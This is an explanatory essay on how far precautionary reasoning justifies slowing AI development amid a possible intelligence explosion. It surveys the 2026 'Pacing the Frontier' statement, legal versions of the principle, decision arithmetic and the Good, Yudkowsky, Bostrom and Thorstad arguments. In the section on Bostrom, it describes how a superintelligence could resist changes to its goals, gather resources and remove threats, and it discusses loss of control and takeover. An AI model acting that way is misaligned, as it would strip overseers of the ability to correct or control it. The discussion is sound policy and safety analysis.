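# Precautionary reasoning about rapid gains in AI capability

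## How cautious to be when AI may improve very fast

Precautionary reasoning supports protective action before anyone has proven that a harm will occur. Governments have applied it for decades to chemicals, medicines and the environment. People now also apply it to the possibility that AI systems will soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, which would speed up progress by an amount nobody can forecast. Both the people who build AI and those who worry about it from outside disagree among themselves about how much caution this possibility justifies, and what kind.

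On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatories. They include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. By 4 August, when the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) endorsed it in a press statement, it had more than 1,300 signatories.

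The signatories are hopeful that AI could bring about a much better future. They say the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. The resulting acceleration is hard to predict, but they see "a real risk" that capability will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances, without necessarily stopping it.

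The AI workers are asking for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" now but do want the possibility of one later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers…*, Fortune, 2026). They were not acting against their employers, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording of the request (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios, 2026).

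The statement is a short precautionary argument. The signatories name a harm they fear, acknowledge that the evidence is incomplete, and call for a measure anyway. The statement is too short to settle most of what people argue about, such as how likely the harm is, what would be lost by slowing down, and what anyone would do with the extra time.

### Four terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that beats every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else does not count. Writers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, requires that it reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Even that system would still have physical and mathematical limits.

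Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and not only through a single program rewriting its own code. People use the term in different senses, so a claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can be true in one sense and false in another. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it in the last sense, for a system that can design and develop its own successor, and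 says that "we are not there yet".

An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability rise at an accelerating rate. The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). "Unquestionably" is too strong, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the AIs' research ability, progress slows even when no humans are involved.

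Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition exactly. Hold outside inputs such as human staff and training hardware fixed. Algorithmic progress then accelerates by itself only if a 1 percent rise in the efficiency of the algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent. (They keep "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. The case for caution does not need anything so strong.)

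An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, for instance by leaving people alive but with no say over their future. Survivors of a war or pandemic that kills millions can rebuild and write better rules, but humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that some writers expect extinction to be the likely result of building superintelligent machines that improve themselves and pursue their own goals.

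The related phrase "loss of control" is broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Whether such a loss amounts to an existential catastrophe depends on how far it reaches and how long it lasts.

### Four unknowns

People who argue about slowing down AI development often disagree about different things. In a comment added to *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that going slower would give people time to make it go well. He makes at least three claims: progress may become explosive, the result may be lethal, and more time would help. A reader can accept any one of these and doubt the others. Gao doesn't say in the comment what people would give up in the meantime.

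**How fast will capability rise?** Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically. Genewein and colleagues think that nobody can reliably forecast the pace or ceiling of progress. AI speeds research up while research gets harder, and the long-run outcome depends on the difference between those two rates. That difference is hard to measure at the start, and small errors in estimating it compound. A quantity that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, while one that grows tenfold every year grows 100,000-fold, so a forecast somewhere in the middle is of little use to a planner.

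A fast rise in AI capability could produce systems that do what people want, and a slow rise could still end badly. How harmful the result is depends largely on misalignment, which means that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended. Researchers at Anthropic say they are least certain about how misalignment would turn out if AI systems built their own successors.

Some dangers would remain even if AI systems behaved well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, new weapons, and haste. To illustrate haste, it describes the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

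**How large are the benefits, and how soon would they come?** The same work describes material abundance for everyone and medicine that greatly lengthens healthy life. But such benefits can arrive years after the capabilities that make them possible. The Anthropic authors point out, for example, that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Some benefits would also arrive without any further advance at the frontier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would spread today's abilities widely. A pause at the frontier would therefore delay only the benefits of later systems, though people who died waiting for a cure would never receive them.

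**Would extra time make things safer?** Advocates of slowing down tend to assume it would, but this may be the hardest of the four questions to answer. Time helps if people use it to test systems, improve security and research alignment, which is the work of making AI follow human intentions. It may do harm if careful developers stop while careless ones catch up, as the Anthropic authors acknowledge, even though they want the world to have the option of a pause.

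Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope self-improving AI will itself produce the breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment would fall behind. If the hopeful are right, some of the knowledge needed to make advanced AI safe will become available only with more advanced AI, so stopping before then would improve safety less than one might think.

### Risk, uncertainty and two pieces of arithmetic

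The signatories use "risk" in its everyday sense, to mean any chance of something bad. Decision theorists use it only when someone can list the possible outcomes and give them reliable probabilities, as a casino can with roulette or an insurer with house fires. When someone can list the outcomes but can't reliably give their probabilities, decision theorists call it uncertainty. An intelligence explosion falls under uncertainty because no one has a record of earlier ones from which to estimate how often they end well. Experts do offer percentages, but these are judgements, and two informed people can differ tenfold without either having made an identifiable mistake.

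The distinction matters because the standard method for choosing under risk needs probabilities. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI project yields a benefit of 100 units if it goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it ends in disaster, and that the chance of disaster is 5 percent. Its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Suppose also that delaying the project would shrink the benefit to 90 but give the developers time to reduce the chance of disaster to 3 percent. The expected value of delaying is then 0.97 × 90 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 57.3, so delay is the better choice. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two rows change only the probabilities.

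| Chance of disaster, going ahead | Chance of disaster, after delay | Expected value, going ahead | Expected value, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 45 | 57.3 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 89 | 83.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 45 | 35.5 |

In the second row, the danger is smaller from the start, so going ahead is better even though delay removes two fifths of the danger, as in the first row. In the third row, the danger is as large as in the first, but going ahead is again better because the extra time does not reduce it. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the danger is nearer 1 percent or 5 percent and on whether extra time reduces it, and nobody can measure either well.

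The size of the loss matters just as much. If the disaster is extinction and someone values it at minus 1,000,000 instead of minus 1,000, then in the 5 percent case delay is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of disaster by about one in 100,000.

The other calculation concerns danger that lasts. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of *h* per month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for *n* months is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. This is a little under 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if the earlier months went well. At the same rate, the chance is about 45 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten.

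A danger that looks small in any one month can thus become more likely than not over many months, which is a reason to reduce it quickly. By the same formula, some slowdowns would not help. A danger of 0.5 percent a month for two years gives about the same total as 1 percent a month for one year, so a slowdown that doubles the length of a dangerous period has to cut the monthly danger by more than half to reduce the total. All this assumes that danger builds up with time. If it comes with each new system instead, regardless of the time between systems, the total has to be calculated by adding up the danger from each system.

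### The parts of a precautionary argument

An argument that runs from "nobody knows how fast AI will improve" to "developers should be ready to slow down" has several joints, and it can fail at any of them. They are easiest to test in this order:

1. The principle. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven a harm. Each version needs a harm condition (which possible harms bring it into play), a knowledge condition (how much evidence of the harm is enough) and a remedy (what people may or must then do).
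2. The feared harm, here an intelligence explosion that ends in an existential catastrophe or something close to it.
3. The evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.
4. The rule for choosing. If the probabilities are unreliable, expected value may be the wrong guide, and some alternatives look mainly at the worst outcome. Any rule also has to cope with the fact that restraint carries unknown dangers of its own.
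5. The value of waiting, which depends on what people would learn in the meantime and whether they could still act on it.
6. The cost of delay, including who bears it.
7. The restraint itself. Earlier precautions against other dangers give some idea of how such measures turn out. The proposals for AI range from bans and pauses to limits on speed or on the danger that a developer may impose on others, and an argument that supports one of them may not support the rest.

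## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle comes from West German environmental law. In the 1970s, lawmakers worried about dying forests and polluted seas banned substances they suspected of causing the damage, without conclusive evidence. The German name is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, meaning care taken beforehand. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) dates the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to protect their fisheries from pollution.

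Supporters of the principle had past failures in mind. Tanja Rechnitzer's *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while there was no scientific proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They also agreed to apply this approach "according to their capabilities", which lets poorer countries do less.

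Principle 15 commits the governments that signed it to very little. It applies only to serious or irreversible damage, covers only cost-effective measures, and rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. As Turner and Hartzell point out, anyone who takes no precautions at all still complies, as long as they don't use that as their justification. A government could do nothing and cite the expense instead.

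In January 1998, 32 people, including treaty negotiators, activists and scientists, met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", however small the harm. It calls for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established every link between cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, must bear the burden of proof. The decision process must be open and democratic, and must cover every alternative, including not going ahead.

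This version is more demanding than Rio, but also vague. Turner and Hartzell complain that the wording leaves open who should take the measures and who should pay for them. It gives no guidance when human health and the environment conflict, as they might over a genetically modified crop that feeds hungry people but endangers wild species. And a "precautionary measure" could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the harm, or arranging in advance to repair it. Someone who says precaution requires a particular policy on AI has to settle the same questions.

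The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to a manual for officials. One of its aims was to stop governments from using precaution as a cover for trade protectionism. Officials may invoke the principle only when they have identified a potentially dangerous effect, evaluated the science as completely as possible, and found that they still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. How much risk society should accept is then a political decision. Whatever measure they choose has to pass several tests:

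- Proportionality: the measure should fit the level of protection that the authorities have chosen. A total ban will often go too far, but the Commission accepts that in certain cases it is the only possible response.
- Consistency: the measure should be similar in scope and nature to those already in force in comparable areas where the science is complete.
- Non-discrimination: officials should treat comparable situations alike.
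- Costs and benefits: officials should compare acting with not acting, in the short and the long term. This includes non-economic matters, such as whether the public would accept the measure.
- Review: the measure should stay in place while the data are inconclusive and the risk is still too high, and officials should re-examine it as the science progresses.

The right response may also be a research project, or no action at all. Two officials who chose different levels of protection against the same danger could both follow the Commission's guidelines, yet one could choose a ban and the other a research grant.

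### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts: a harm condition (he calls it a damage condition), a knowledge condition and a remedy. The three texts define these parts differently.

| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No using uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
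| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links unproven | Precautionary measures of an unspecified kind |
| European Commission | Effects inconsistent with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from a research project to a ban |

Changing any one part can make a version weaker or stronger. Suppose a rule reads: "If field studies show that a pesticide kills wild bees in large numbers, the maker must print a warning on the label." If the harm condition becomes the death of any bees, the rule covers many more products. If the knowledge condition becomes a single worrying laboratory result, the rule takes effect years earlier. If the remedy becomes a ban, the rule covers the same products at the same time but costs the makers far more. All three changes make the rule stronger,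 so it helps to ask which part someone has in mind when they call a version "strong".

Precautionary rules also differ in whether they permit or require the remedy. The philosopher Per Sandin counts this distinction as a fourth part of a rule, as Daniel Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014).

The knowledge condition is the hardest part to get right, because it can be too weak or too strong. Manson considers a version he calls the "catastrophe principle", in which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to trigger the remedy. He rejects it with an argument that critics have long used against Pascal's wager. Pascal thought that the mere possibility of eternal suffering was reason enough to believe in God. Critics reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Likewise, for all anyone knows, the precaution could itself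 lead to a catastrophe. People who say that even the slightest chance of extinction justifies banning advanced AI are using the catastrophe principle, and the same objection applies to them.

Requiring strong evidence before anyone may invoke the principle doesn't work either. Turner and Hartzell note that the principle is meant for cases of scientific uncertainty, and this requirement would exclude those cases.

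David Resnik proposes a middle way, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is to act on threats that are "plausible and serious". He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a close precedent or a good analogy, even if nobody can give it a probability. The economist Alan Randall adds that the standard of evidence should be lower when the remedy would produce information about the danger. On his view, requiring AI companies to test their systems should take less evidence than requiring them to stop, assuming the tests would teach people more.

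### Acting, believing and proving

So far this section has treated the principle as a rule about what to do. Some authors make it more exact by equating it with a rule from decision theory, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Other versions are rules about what to believe or how to reach a decision, so two people who defend the precautionary principle may have different kinds of rule in mind.

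Versions of the principle about belief start from two possible errors, reporting an effect that doesn't exist (a false positive) and missing one that does (a false negative). In ordinary research, false positives are usually worse, because they add errors to the knowledge that others build on. For a regulator, missing a real danger can be worse, because people get hurt. Some philosophers therefore think that regulators should tolerate more false positives than researchers do. John Harris and Søren Holm object that systematically giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety will distort a person's beliefs.

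One way around this objection is to treat caution as a working assumption. Toxicologists often set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerated by 100. They do this to leave a margin of safety, not because they believe people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals, and they should replace the number when they know more. An AI developer could likewise plan as if a model were somewhat more capable than its test results suggest, without believing that it is.

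Procedural versions of the principle say how people should decide, and the most contested procedural question is who bears the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers in the European Union usually have to show that a product is dangerous. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, however, the maker has to show that the product is safe before selling it. When officials take a precautionary measure, they may also put the burden on the makers of other products, but only case by case.

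Bearing the burden of proof means that the maker has to reach some threshold of evidence, which can be high or low, just as the critics would have to if the burden were theirs. Critics sometimes take it to mean that the maker has to prove safety with absolute certainty, which would end most innovation. Rechnitzer calls this a misconception.

Who has the burden of proof matters little when there is a lot of evidence, because whichever side is right could meet it. When there is little evidence, the burden decides the outcome. On the same evidence, a product stays on the market if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if its maker has to prove that it is safe. There is little direct evidence either way about an intelligence explosion, so people who agree on every fact can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about who has the burden of proof.

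The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product's risks. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that a company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but may prefer not to if everyone presumes it is. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. People who want to regulate an activity would provide some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would have to provide certain information to get approval.

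### Trivial or unusable?

Many critics think the principle fails however one states it. In the weak version, uncertainty doesn't justify inaction in the face of a serious threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this trivial because everyone already complies with it. In the strong version, any scientifically plausible and serious hazard requires precaution. This version seems unusable because precautions have hazards too, so the principle can forbid the steps it recommends. Steel calls this pair of criticisms the dilemma objection.

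Steel denies that the weak version is trivial. He reads it as a rule for choosing decision methods, which excludes any method that uncertainty can prevent from reaching a decision. A cost-benefit analysis that needs numerical probabilities fails this test when nobody has the numbers, and an official who insists on it may never decide. It is also doubtful that everyone already follows the weak version. Rechnitzer cites historical studies of many cases in which people argued against regulation, despite some evidence of harm, because the link was not beyond dispute.

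The debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, shows how much the weak version can do. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, which said that the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about scenarios with "no basis in reality". If the group had said that the danger was real but not yet certain, the weak version would have been a good answer. But the group denied that there was a plausible danger at all. That is the main disagreement about AI, and the weak version doesn't settle it.

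The strong version needs more revision. Steel argues that ignoring threats below a fixed standard of evidence may not remove the contradiction, because the side effects of a precaution may meet the same standard. Sandin suggests considering only the danger at issue in the context. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm just because the discussion started with another one.

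Steel's own solution is to define proportionality precisely, as consistency plus efficiency. Consistency (in a different sense from the Commission's) means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

Applied to AI, one version of the principle is "if an action could possibly lead to human extinction, ban it". Building superintelligence could possibly lead to extinction, but so could banning it, for example if a superintelligent system would have stopped a deadly pandemic. This version fails the consistency test because it recommends against its own remedy. A stricter version could raise the knowledge condition to "if there is a detailed and scientifically credible account of how the action would lead to extinction". If building superintelligence meets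 this condition and banning it doesn't, this version can consistently recommend a ban. If both meet it, this version fails too, and its defender has to raise the condition again or find a remedy with less dangerous side effects.

To choose a version, Steel would first set a safety target and define harm as missing that target. He would then pick the least demanding knowledge condition that allows a consistent recommendation. This answers the charge of incoherence, but advocates of a ban still need to show that the evidence for the danger they fear is better than the evidence for the dangers of a ban. To meet the efficiency requirement, they also need to show that no less burdensome measure would meet the same safety target.

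Some people doubt that this kind of repair can fully succeed. If a version of the principle makes no exception for small risks, any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, could outweigh any benefit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two natural ways of adding an exception each violate some condition that the author thinks a good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. The author says the proof does not apply to some interpretations of the principle.

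### The October 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a strong version of the principle. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. By July 2026, the statement had 71,390 signatures.

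The harm condition is in a short paragraph of context, which lists feared outcomes ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to "potential human extinction". These harms are very different, and someone could think that extinction justifies a prohibition while unemployment calls for a more generous welfare state.

The knowledge condition is unusual in that the signatories set a high standard for evidence of safety but none for evidence of danger, mentioning only that the companies' plans have "raised concerns". The safety standard is a very demanding form of the Wingspread burden of proof, since a company that had convinced itself or even a regulator that its system was safe would still have to wait for scientists in general to agree.

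The remedy is a ban on development, which is stricter than the rule for medicines. A drug company may make a new drug and test it on volunteers before getting approval to sell it, so much of the evidence of safety comes from the drug itself. The signatories fear development itself, so the evidence would have to come from theory and less capable systems.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, made a related objection, which Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for never building superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part worried him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. He also thought that only some kind of global coordination could enforce a prohibition, and that such coordination could turn out very badly.

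Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reads it more narrowly, as ruling out only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, so ordinary AI work could continue. He also doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That standard is sensible, but it requires less certainty than the one in the statement. Scientists could agree that a 1 percent chance of disaster was acceptable without agreeing that development "will be done safely".

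Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the lack of detail. He said people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

Public buy-in is a different kind of condition because it does not depend on evidence, and the public could refuse even if every scientist were satisfied. It resembles the Wingspread demand for a democratic process. Readers who think people should have a say in a change this large have a reason to include it, though concern for safety alone provides no obvious one.

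One can weaken this demand by changing one part at a time. One version shifts the burden of proof to the critics: "Governments should prohibit the development of any system for which there is credible scientific evidence that people could not control it." A company could then go ahead until its critics produced the evidence. Another version keeps the burden on the company but weakens the remedy: "Before developing superintelligence, a company must publish its evidence of safety and let independent experts comment." The experts' views would be public, but nobody could stop the company. The weakest version would follow Rio: "Lack of certainty about the dangers of superintelligence is no reason to postpone cost-effective safety measures." A company could agree to this version without changing anything it does.

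The AI workers' request of July 2026 falls somewhere between these. The workers want governments to prepare a remedy, but they leave open when to use it.

### Whether the law already requires caution

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to adopt a precautionary principle for AI. They first claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, as well as a World Trade Organization agreement that allows provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient.

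Next they argue that AI meets the harm condition, "serious or irreversible damage", because so many leading experts are alarmed. In a 2022 survey, over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The experts disagree about how likely this is, but under the principle their disagreement does not justify waiting. The authors compare AI with climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations spoke for small island states that could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

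The third step turns permission to act into a duty. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights drew on the precautionary principle when it ruled against Romania for failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. Druzin and colleagues combine such rulings with the human right to life and conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the danger of extinction.

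The first step is the most doubtful. The paper's footnotes cite a World Trade Organization panel, which found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a principle of general international law and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. Even the 2011 opinion on seabed mining referred only to "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. A court that agreed with Trouwborst could accept all the paper's claims about the danger of AI and still find no duty.

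If a court accepted the whole argument, it would still have to decide what the duty requires, and the authors concede that the principle's exact meaning is unclear. The rulings they cite mostly concern assessing a danger properly, telling the public about it, cooperating with other states and taking "appropriate" measures. A government could do all of that and still allow companies to build superintelligence.

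## The case for caution from a possible intelligence explosion

Anyone who wants to restrain AI on precautionary grounds has to explain how the harm would come about. For superintelligence, the usual explanation is an intelligence explosion that people fail to control. Several writers built up the argument over half a century, and it comes down to five lines:

1. AI systems can come to do the research that produces better AI.
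2. Capability may then rise faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.
3. If people lose control at that stage, they may get no second try.
4. Most of the benefits of advanced AI would still be available later.
5. So, while nobody knows how fast capability would rise, developers should be cautious.

The first three lines describe a danger, and the fourth suggests that avoiding it would require little sacrifice. Someone who rejects the fourth can believe in the danger and still want to go ahead, just as a patient who needs an operation now may accept its risks.

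Critics usually make a step in this argument less likely rather than refute it outright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees a 90 percent chance that AI takes over AI research, a 50 percent chance that people then lose control, and a 40 percent chance that they never regain it. The chance of permanently losing control is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 percent. If a critic persuades the reader to lower the 50 percent to 5 percent, the result falls to 1.8 percent, which many people would still find far too high for a technology that could kill everyone.

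### Where the premises came from

Good's 1965 paper supplied the first premise, on the ground that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good wrote that human survival depends on "the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine (quoted in organism.earth's collection), and he did not conclude that anyone should wait. Most of the later argument is about his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993).

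Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to turn Good's idea into a warning. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he argued that an AI might become far more capable very quickly, and that it would not need to hate people to kill them, because it might have another use for their atoms. In the same year, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated how quickly AI could improve itself, in blog posts that later became a book.

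Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained why a rise in capability might catch people unprepared. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for him to shut it down after 28 minutes.

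The output of Fermi's reactor grew slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same neutron multiplication factor, *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and raised *k* in careful steps. Someone who just piled on uranium and watched the graph would have had no warning. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands AI well enough to know where the equivalent threshold lies, or whether there is one. He adds that an intelligence explosion would not necessarily be bad, since the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

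The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that if people build AI as intelligent as themselves, it will lead to more intelligent AI, and that in turn to AI far beyond human intelligence. The central assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", and one possible defeater is that people decide to prevent that step.

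In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon saw a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow. They argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They wanted to make a controlled explosion more likely, so they saw caution as a way to get those benefits safely.

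Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the fullest case that a failure would be final. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. Goals that sound harmless can also go wrong. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Whatever its goal, a superintelligence could have reason to gather resources, remove threats to itself and resist attempts to change that goal. Bostrom urges delaying human-level AI until someone works out how to control the more intelligent systems that come after it.

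### Doom, a coin flip, or a danger nobody can rule out

The most pessimistic recent version of this case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a shorter statement to which both also contributed, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone who believes this hardly needs a precautionary principle, because ordinary expected-value reasoning already favors stopping if extinction is the likely result.

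Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is less sure but still wants a pause now. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it to say that the basic debates about AI safety are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course.

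Irving's use of 50 percent is honest, but ignorance alone doesn't lead to that figure. Suppose survival depends on three independent questions, each a coin flip. The chance that people die is 12.5 percent if all three have to go wrong, and 87.5 percent if any one is enough. Irving's figure therefore has to rest on a view of how AI could fail, and critics should examine that view.

Yudkowsky and Irving also disagree about what a pause could achieve. In their August 2026 debate, transcribed by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, a few years of extra research will not be enough. Irving has co-founded an organisation, Resolution, to do that research.

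*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites leading experts who consider the risk of an AI takeover substantial. However, it rejects the idea that everything depends on alignment, and it mostly recommends preparation, such as designing institutions before the explosion makes everyone too busy.

Yoshua Bengio's position is the closest to the precautionary principle as regulators use it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, invokes the principle by name and proposes a different kind of AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. His case therefore holds against most objections that only lower the probability, but it is open to Manson's objection to the "catastrophe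 principle".

### Would the gains run away?

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that better AI would keep producing still better AI at a rising rate. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim of such unusual growth needs strong evidence, which its supporters have not supplied. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. For example, by 2014 the chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so. He also argues that huge increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance, as in computer chess, and that the parts of research nobody can speed up can limit the pace of the whole.

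Yudkowsky had considered a version of this objection, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". If each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more effort than the last, an AI that tries to improve itself will soon gain almost nothing. He replied that evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more effort to get from early hominids to modern humans, though he admitted the comparison was very oversimplified.

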